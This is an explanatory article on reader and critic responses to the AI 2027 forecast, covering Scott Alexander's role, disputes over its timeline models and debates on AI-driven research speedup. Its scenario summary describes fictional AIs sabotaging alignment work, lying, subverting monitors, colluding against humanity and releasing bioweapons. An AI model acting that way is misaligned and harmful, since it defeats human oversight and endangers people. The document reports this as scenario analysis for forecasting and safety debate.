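# How Astral Codex Ten readers responded to the AI 2027 scenario

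## What is AI 2027, and what part did Scott Alexander play in it?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and, within about three years, become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Five authors published it online in April 2025. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advisory group; Romeo Dean, then finishing a computer science degree at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo had founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. Alongside the scenario, the group released research supplements on timelines (when AI will reach a given level of ability), takeoff (how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence), compute (the computing power used to train and run AI and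 to test research ideas), AI goals, and security.

Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. Its readers argue at length in the comments under each post and in a weekly open thread. They also have an unofficial Reddit forum, r/slatestarcodex. Deku-shrub and Ruby list it among the blog's outposts in their entry *Slate Star Codex* on LessWrong, a connected forum that carries many of Alexander's posts. Because Alexander co-wrote the scenario, these readers were among the first to dispute it. This account draws on the blog's comment sections and connected forums such as LessWrong, but not on threads from the subreddit.

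### The story

*AI 2027* (2025) opens in the middle of 2025. Companies advertise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, as personal assistants. The agents get many tasks wrong, and few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better and sometimes save a programmer days of work. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. By the end of the year, OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacentres and has trained Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.

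In early 2026 in the scenario, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, the improvement of its training methods, by 50%. AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. Because it covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to run, it can be far smaller than the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

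China, short of advanced chips and about six months behind, begins to nationalise its AI research around a company called DeepCent. Late in 2026, a cheap version of Agent-1 causes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Through the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines on graphs of compute and benchmark scores. It warns that its uncertainty grows substantially from January 2027, when AI's contribution to AI research starts to bend those lines.

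Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2027 China steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy a file of about 2.5 terabytes from 25 servers in under two hours, according to the text that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there with Kokotajlo's permission. The American president responds by authorising cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

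In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Most of the later argument over dates is about when this milestone will be reached. AI 2027 dates it mainly by extending a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need compute and each extra unit of coding labour adds less than the last.

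The multiplier reaches ten by June and about fifty in September, with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that the goals it acquired in training differ from the ones its makers wrote down. Training rewarded success on hard tasks but could check honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-3, which tests its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotage. OpenBrain's human alignment researchers explain their concerns in an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the firm. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. At this point the reader picks one of two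 endings.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials while subverting the systems that monitor it. The United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a peace at humanity's expense, under which a shared successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone, because people are in the way of its expansion.

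The "slowdown" ending starts from the opposite vote, also 6–4. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions the copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it multiplies the pace of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To keep the American lead, the president arranges for five trailing companies to sell their compute to OpenBrain. Aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028, followed by a treaty with China and great prosperity. But a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether it ever gives up that power. The authors recommended neither course, and thought the technical assumptions behind the slowdown ending were optimistic.

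### Why Kokotajlo's forecast carried weight

In August 2021 Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years in AI. More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted training runs costing $100 million, American controls on chip exports, models that reason step by step in text, and heavier use of compute while a model is answering. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He was not free to speculate in public while he worked there, so he never published the sequel he had promised on 2027 and beyond. He broke with the company in mid-2024.

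Alexander built his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), around this record. "He got it all right," he wrote, and then took some of it back. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, where Kokotajlo had put it in mid-2024. AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, and he had expected that in 2025. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he foresaw did not come. The last stretch, from mid-2025 through 2026, was still untested. (Alexander also stretched the lead a little: he put the essay two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was about fifteen months.)

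Both of the misdated events happened earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, so in this small sample he did not predict events too early. But the sample covers years in which AI did little to speed up AI research. The claims about 2027 depend on that speedup becoming a feedback loop, which the 2021 essay did not have to predict correctly. Alexander wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

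### What the authors believed at launch

When work on AI 2027 began in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was nobody's median estimate. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year and because, Alexander added, "it would be annoying to change".

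A median date is the date by which an event is 50% likely. A modal date is the single most likely one. The two come apart whenever a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities, as in this invented example:

| Year of the event | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% |
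| Later, or never | 27% | – |

The most likely single year is 2027, so that is the mode. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028, which is the median. A forecaster with these beliefs can call 2027 the best single guess and still think the event is nearly twice as likely to happen after 2027, or never, as to happen by the end of that year.

The other authors expected slower progress. Their median forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their modes from 2027 to 2028, according to the text in Manuel's repost. Alexander said the rest of the team, including himself, expected the intelligence explosion in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers treat the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

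That description fits the start of the explosion, which the authors thought was early, better than its length. AI 2027 calls the climb during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, "roughly our median guess", but allows that it could go up to five times slower or faster.

Some readers outside the team held similar dates. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives 2028 as its writer's single most likely year for humanity losing control. It also describes the team's timeline as close to the aggregate opinion on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. In November 2025 the team added a note near the top of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many people had taken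 the title for a plain prediction, and an argument had begun over whose fault that was.

### Alexander's part

Alexander joined in October 2024 as an unpaid, part-time volunteer. In the launch post, he disclaimed credit for the forecast and for most of the writing and publicity. His co-authors wrote that he had "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style". To produce that content, the team wrote the story period by period to an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

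Some of the attention still went to Alexander. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a leading critic of the forecast, introduced the scenario as a short story "penned by Scott Alexander". That is a fair description of his work on the prose, but it is easy to misread as crediting him with the numbers. Alexander had sought some of this attention. He went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Kokotajlo at the launch, hoping his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor appearing beside an aid expert to discuss a famine.

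His second post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), listed what he had changed his mind about while working on the project, and he said the opinions were his alone. He now expected hacking to be the first AI skill to alarm governments, ahead of bioterrorism. He thought open-source models would lag too far behind to check a superintelligence if takeoff lasted only a year or two. He also argued that safety would depend on a handful of company insiders, and so opposed campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he warned that he had not checked this idea with experts. The forecasters expected superintelligence to convert the economy to robot production in about a year, compared with the roughly three years the United States took to convert its industry to war production in the 1940s. Alexander was sceptical, but admitted that he could object only "based on vague heuristics".

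The team then took questions from readers in an ACX open thread. People asked whether language models could reach general intelligence at all, what would happen if investors' money ran out, and why chip production stayed slow in the story while robotics advanced quickly. One demanded to know why anyone who expected extinction by 2030 was not resorting to violence, and replies called that unethical and self-defeating. Another commenter wrote that most of the people they knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair", and asked what it would take for the team to call for a pause. The team answered that one of its next projects was a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and companies. It was not always obvious who was speaking for the project, and one reader posted a list of the team's members, which did not include Alexander.

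In December 2025 Alexander made the separation formal. He wrote in *Open Thread 412* that the AI Futures Project did not employ him, that he did not represent it, and that he would stop writing for its blog. He thought the podcast had made him look more central than he was. He was also concerned about public relations, because the team thought hard about its image while he was "more of a loose cannon" who sometimes defended its members more vociferously than they wished. He still agreed with their forecasts, apart from the slight disagreements he had already aired, and might still do occasional unpaid writing for them, which they would acknowledge publicly. His earlier defences of AI 2027 on ACX are therefore best read as those of a collaborator who believed in the forecast but had no authority to speak for the project.

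The promised recommendations came out in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as what the team thinks should happen instead of AI 2027. In this scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

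Plan A also used some of Alexander's writing, but less than AI 2027 did. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he explained that he was not a co-author this time, partly because he had written less and partly so that he could discuss the plan freely with less "PR blowback". He remained proud of his part. He also credited AI 2027 with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like that year's fight over Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

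## Were the forecast's dates too early?

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026, both expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 after all. They changed the dates partly in response to events and partly because readers found mistakes in the model behind them.

### How the original model worked

In the timelines supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and his co-forecasters used two methods to estimate when a leading company would have a superhuman coder.

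The simpler model extended METR's trend in time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and the code doubled the current horizon until it reached that length. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while a colleague chose six weeks. The code then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

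The team preferred a method called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI is expected to match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon only as far as month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests. Finally, it adds an estimated delay for each difference between those tasks and real work, such as the complexity of large engineering projects. Titotal put the central estimates at about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the gaps.

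Both methods gave a lot of weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland put its probability at 45%, and in the superexponential runs every doubling took 10% less time. The code also applied a separate feedback loop to every run, in which AI speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" runs curved upwards.

### What titotal found

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published the critique in June 2025 on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. On LessWrong it landed in front of much of Alexander's audience. It also concerned ACX directly, because he had posted a version of one of the graphs that titotal disputed.

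The write-up gave four reasons for superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But if older models sat unreleased for longer, progress since then has taken more time than the release dates suggest, which counts against superexponential growth. Another was that METR's doubling time had dropped to 3.5 months over 2024–25, compared with 7 months since 2019, but data from so few models could equally fit a new steady rate or a blip. The third was that going from a week to a year is easier than going from an hour to a week, but no measurement supported this. The last was that a superhuman AI must have an infinite time horizon, an argument the forecasters themselves had not fully endorsed.

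Oddly, the chosen curve also reaches an infinite time horizon within a finite time, whatever the starting horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total.

| Illustration: months needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 5 months |
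|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 167 hours (a working month) | 27 | 37 |
| From 1 second to 167 hours | 43 | 96 |

Starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour delays the forecast by only 16 months if the doublings accelerate, compared with 59 months if each doubling takes the same time. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had noticed the same thing in the real code. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

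titotal then compared the write-up with the code. The forecasters had described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which put the date of matching the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulations never used that curve. They ran on dates that each forecaster had entered by judgement, and Lifland's 80% range went from September 2025 to January 2031. (titotal at first said that the write-up omitted these inputs, then corrected this, since one of its tables did list them.) Nor did the graph that Alexander had called "AI 2027's prediction" come from the model. Lifland had meant it to give a rough sense of the forecast. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, where the code used 10%, and it left out METR's two earliest models, which would have made the fit look worse.

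The model also fitted the past badly. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 3–30%. titotal then fitted two simple accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only eleven data points, too few to show which curve was right.

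### What the forecasters conceded and what they kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped the argument about release delays and agreed that the graph misrepresented the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave a fuller answer in December 2025. A bug in how the code phased in AI's help with research had made the median about nine months too early. The team fixed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and made some small changes of its own. Together, these changes moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

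By the team's own reckoning, the original dates were more than two years too early on this method. But 30% is still a serious possibility, and nobody on the team had claimed to be certain about 2027.

The forecasters still defended superexponential growth, and now thought they should have given it more than a 45% chance. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would therefore have an unlimited time horizon, and a curve that reaches infinity after a finite amount of progress must eventually grow faster than an exponential. They also argued that very long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing errors, so an AI that improves at those skills should lengthen its horizon quickly.

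The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, and the dates depend on that. Lifland guessed that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between week-long and month-long tasks. He also estimated, without checking what his answers implied for the forecast, that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He settled on a single rate of 8% for the next model because he found no comparably simple curve that fitted his intuitions better. Small changes in the rate can shift the dates a great deal. In the example above, cutting it from 10% to 5% moves the point of infinity from 50 months to 100.

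Lifland accepted that anyone who rejects inherent superexponential growth should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still above 10%. Some readers had already rejected it. One, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong reply to titotal, had set the chance of such growth to about zero in the code but missed most of the other faults.

On starting conditions, the AI Futures Project replied that titotal had changed the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time, which should depend on how capable the AI already is. In the example, if a doubling takes 5 months at a horizon of one hour, it should take about 17 months at one second. This is a fair answer, and it removes the absurd result, because starting at one second instead of one hour then adds about ten years, not 16 months.

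Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defended the model but accepted much of the critique. He agreed that the nanosecond result showed that something was wrong, and suggested applying the superexponential part only once horizons reach several minutes. He also thought nearly every parameter needed more uncertainty, but pointed out that this makes both very early and very late dates more likely. He defended accelerating growth by comparison with people, arguing that anyone who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard.

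Zvi also objected that titotal was applying the standards of physics to a question on which people must act anyway. Lifland made the same point using the example of law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over decades, so anyone who enrols is betting, knowingly or not, that AI won't upend the profession first. titotal had offered no rival forecast, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team agreed, but added that such plans must also hold up if AI arrives soon.

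### The models that replaced it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. A reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast's range. The AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress could widen it, partly because growth in compute and staff would slow in later years.

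The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept to METR's faster recent trend, so the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the doubling time, which METR measures, this requirement is a judgement.

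In August, the team acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also accepted that disagreement over superexponential growth leads to vastly different dates. They added two other ways of setting the target. One extrapolates the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's revenue, which requires guessing what that revenue will be when the automated coder arrives.

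The other method, which they trusted most, uses coding uplift. They estimate the uplift, subtract one to count only what AI adds, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

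This avoids the argument about infinity, but the starting figure is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Answers to an internal survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029 and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but the forecasters had picked the inputs themselves and conceded that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

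### The scenario against events

A more direct check is to compare the scenario with what happened, though not every detail counts equally. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland agreed that many of the concrete events were individually unlikely and said the team had tried to get the most important points right.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each measurable prediction as a pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned compute, so the overall figure averages by category. Most of the descriptive predictions held up. For example, personal-assistant agents struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents took off. But the race between American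 companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

By August 2026 the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Lifland and colleagues calculated that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also listed clear misses. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects and is concentrating its chips in one effort by mid-2026. They saw no sign of this, although Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. The scenario's leading company is also secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled insiders by then. They doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that standard, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents. Their largest error was on public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They suspected that it was a poor measure, and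 one commenter replied that their own sense of rising interest came from an unrepresentative circle.

These misses matter more for the scenario's politics than for its dates, because the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public has noticed it. Even accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are limited evidence for 2027, because the scenario's feedback loop doesn't start to change the trends until that year.

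The first estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development came in the autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

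This is the best evidence so far for the original dates, but it depends on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI would be adding only about a quarter to the pace. The five-month lead also measures something different from the 70–90% figure, which averages over many kinds of prediction. The team published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the conclusion.

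### Alexander's own dates

In May 2026, Alexander defended the AI trend in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which answers the common objection that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. He replied that the curve need not flatten just when someone is looking at it. Without a detailed model, he argued, the default guess should be that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which for AI meant roughly seven more years. This supports the idea that growth will continue, but not that it will accelerate.

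In June, before the November update, he set out his own forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his most likely scenario, it arrived in 2031. He said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's then-current dates, and sided with Lifland's later ones over Kokotajlo's.

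In a footnote he said he had not changed his mind since AI 2027, and pointed to his launch post, where he had put his median in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Both dates were later than the scenario's. The year 2034 is somewhat later than the early 2030s, but the launch post was about the intelligence explosion, which might begin with AI that is good at research and still poor at most office jobs. The two dates are therefore compatible on a generous reading.

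He also quoted a 2025 remark that is harder to reconcile with his new numbers. In it he gave about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario, in which AI surpasses the best humans at everything by the end of 2027. In *My AI Opinions* he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI would go from there to beating top human geniuses in most fields within a year. The two are linked, because AI that speeds up its own development would make both more likely. If they were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%, and it gets near 20% only if AGI that arrived by 2027 would almost always go on to beat those geniuses within a year. His forecast had probably moved somewhat later without his noticing.

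A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments offered to test the 25% figure with a bet. Alexander would win $3,000 if employment in knowledge work collapsed by the end of 2027, and lose $1,000 otherwise. But his 25% was for AI that could do the jobs, and he had forecast separately how long employers would take to use it for them. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. Another commenter multiplied the two figures and got a 1 in 16 chance of that happening by 2030, which makes three-to-one odds for 2027 a bad bet even for someone who fully believes the forecast. Employment may also be a poor measure of what AI can do. One commenter claimed that AI already wrote more than 90% of code while the market for programmers had barely changed, and a deep enough recession could win Alexander the bet without any AGI.

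## Could AI speed up research and the economy as fast as the scenario says?

Even if a superhuman coder arrived early, the rest of AI 2027 would depend on two further claims. The first is that AI would speed up AI research inside data centres enough to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence in about a year. The second is that superintelligence would then rebuild the physical economy nearly as fast. In 2025 Alexander argued for the first claim but doubted the second.

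### How research could speed itself up

People who expect a slow takeoff usually point to two bottlenecks, as Alexander explained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Limited compute slows improvements in AI, while factory construction and regulation slow its effects on the economy. If both matter, AI spends decades in a cycle of getting a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the extra chips to get a little smarter again.

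The forecasters thought research could speed up without new chips. The dates in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assume no increase in training compute.

Alexander's argument starts from the estimate that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Sceptics reply that finding those algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Alexander called this objection "directionally correct" but still expected intelligence to help in many small ways, such as letting researchers who think faster get more done with the same chips. The team had also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with a lot of AI help but no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Each small gain brings the next one sooner, and the team calculated that together they would lead to superintelligence in about a year.

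The survey supports only the start of this process. The researchers were imagining a situation nobody had experienced, and "somewhat faster" is far less than the fiftyfold speedup the scenario reaches in September 2027.

Alexander also gave a calculation in which the old rate of AI progress is 1, with 0.5 coming from algorithms and 0.5 from growth in compute. If compute stops growing and algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster, the total is 10 × 0.5 = 5, or five times the old rate. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold gain, which is the part sceptics dispute. If research also needs experiments, ten times as much labour may produce much less than ten times the progress. In the illustration below, algorithmic progress grows either in proportion to labour or only with its square root.

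| Illustration, with compute fixed | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress (old rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, in proportion | 10 times | 5 |
| 10 times the labour, square root | 3.2 times | 1.6 |
| 4 times the labour, square root | 2 times | 1 |
| 100 times the labour, square root | 10 times | 5 |

With the square root, a company needs four times as much labour just to make up for the lost growth in compute, and a hundred times as much to reach Alexander's figure. AI 2027 already includes such a bottleneck, since its huge workforce of superhuman coders only quadruples algorithmic progress, but the multiplier then keeps climbing. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* asks how even superintelligent AIs could make research 2,500 times faster when much of the work is running experiments. At that rate, a year's progress would take three and a half hours, less time than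 many single experiments take.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If experiments take half of a project's time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project gets only twice as fast. The best answer is that smarter researchers would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* guessed that the typical employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by that tenfold gap twice over would use compute 100 times better than that employee. This would greatly ease the bottleneck, but both the tenfold gap and the assumption that it continues beyond the human range are guesses.

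### What readers objected to

In spring 2025, several commenters on Astral Codex Ten doubted that AI could do research at all while it still made up facts. One had been following an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to play a Pokémon game. Claude would wrongly decide that the path from A to C did not go through B, then repeat a failed plan until the false belief happened to drop out of its memory. The commenter argued that research often lacks the almost immediate correction that a game provides. Another commenter's wife had used AI to compile entries from a reference book. It invented only one, but the couple had to look up all of them to find it, so they saved almost no work.

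Others replied that good engineers also make mistakes and fix them, and that each new model hallucinated less. The team's side then gave what it called the main thesis of AI 2027, that AI only needs to become good enough to do AI research, after which "all the remaining issues get solved faster than you expect".

That is a good reply about skills AI can acquire late, such as finding its way around the physical world, but not about hallucinations, because an AI that can't notice its own false beliefs will struggle to do the research. It also doesn't answer an objection from a software engineer whose product was built around language models. The engineer found AI useful for routine code but "basically worthless" on problems they had to figure out, and thought AI research consisted mostly of such problems. Both objections depend on whether AI has since become able to do research tasks.

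The team's answer on data efficiency is stronger. People learn from far fewer examples than AI does, and a commenter was surprised that the team expected AI to catch up only after the intelligence explosion. The commenter argued that AI would then automate repetitive work, while people who could handle one-off problems, such as repair technicians, would become "worth their weight in gold". But AI can practise coding on as many automatically tested problems as a company can generate, so it might master AI research without learning as efficiently as people do. Judging which experiments are worth running is harder to practise this way, because the feedback is slower and requires compute.

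Another reader asked whether the team had allowed for ideas getting harder to find, as Alexander had often described in other sciences. The team's method can account for this, because it starts by estimating how long people alone would take to reach each milestone, and harder ideas should lengthen that estimate. It then divides the estimate by the speedup from AI, so a step that would take people four years takes about ten months at a speedup of five. Whether progress accelerates still depends on how quickly ideas get harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, doing more research won't make up for it.

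In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress accelerates only if the returns to software research are high enough to outweigh both the growing difficulty of ideas and the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Under the square-root rule, that makes research 1.41 times as fast. If each doubling also makes new ideas 20% less productive, the net effect is 1.41 × 0.8 = 1.13, and progress accelerates. If ideas become 40% less productive, it is 1.41 × 0.6 = 0.85, and progress slows. So an intelligence explosion is possible even with an experiment bottleneck as severe as the square root, but a modest change in how fast ideas get harder can prevent it.

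Readers also disagreed about how much room for improvement is left. One commenter warned against assuming that a tenfold gain in efficiency was lying around "like a $20 bill", and claimed that software had been using computers less efficiently for 40 years. Others pointed out that this is true mainly of programs that spend their time waiting for a user. Where speed matters, programmers have made large gains, including a thousandfold improvement in five years to the part of the Go programming language that frees unused memory. Ten years of AI research had also made algorithms many times more efficient. That is a good reason to expect further gains, but it doesn't show how far they will go, and compute was growing over the same period.

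Another commenter objected that "9 women can't make a baby in a month", referring to biology and materials science, where new knowledge takes slow physical experiments. Someone else pointed out that civil engineers still test structures on shaking tables because simulations aren't good enough. These objections do little to weaken the scenario's claim about AI research, which needs chips and not laboratories, but they are much more serious for its claims about what superintelligence would do next.

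### What has changed since

The evidence on research tasks is now much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So it is no longer plausible that hallucinations or a lack of originality keep AI out of research altogether.

But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Although some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, OpenAI called people "central to AI development". By Amdahl's law, the tasks AI can't finish limit the overall speedup. If a researcher has a fixed list of equally long tasks, and AI finishes 46% of them instantly while the rest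 take as long as before, the list gets done about 1.9 times as fast. At 23%, the share in March, it would get done about 1.3 times as fast. Real gains could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it can't finish alone, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also changed its takeoff model. The old version applied each new algorithm immediately, when in practice a company has to train a model before it can benefit. Adding the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model was missing other such delays, so in a quarter of its simulated runs he required at least six months between the automated coder and AI as good as the top experts at nearly everything. But the model also leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Lifland shortened his own takeoff forecast to allow for that, and Halstead thought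 including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

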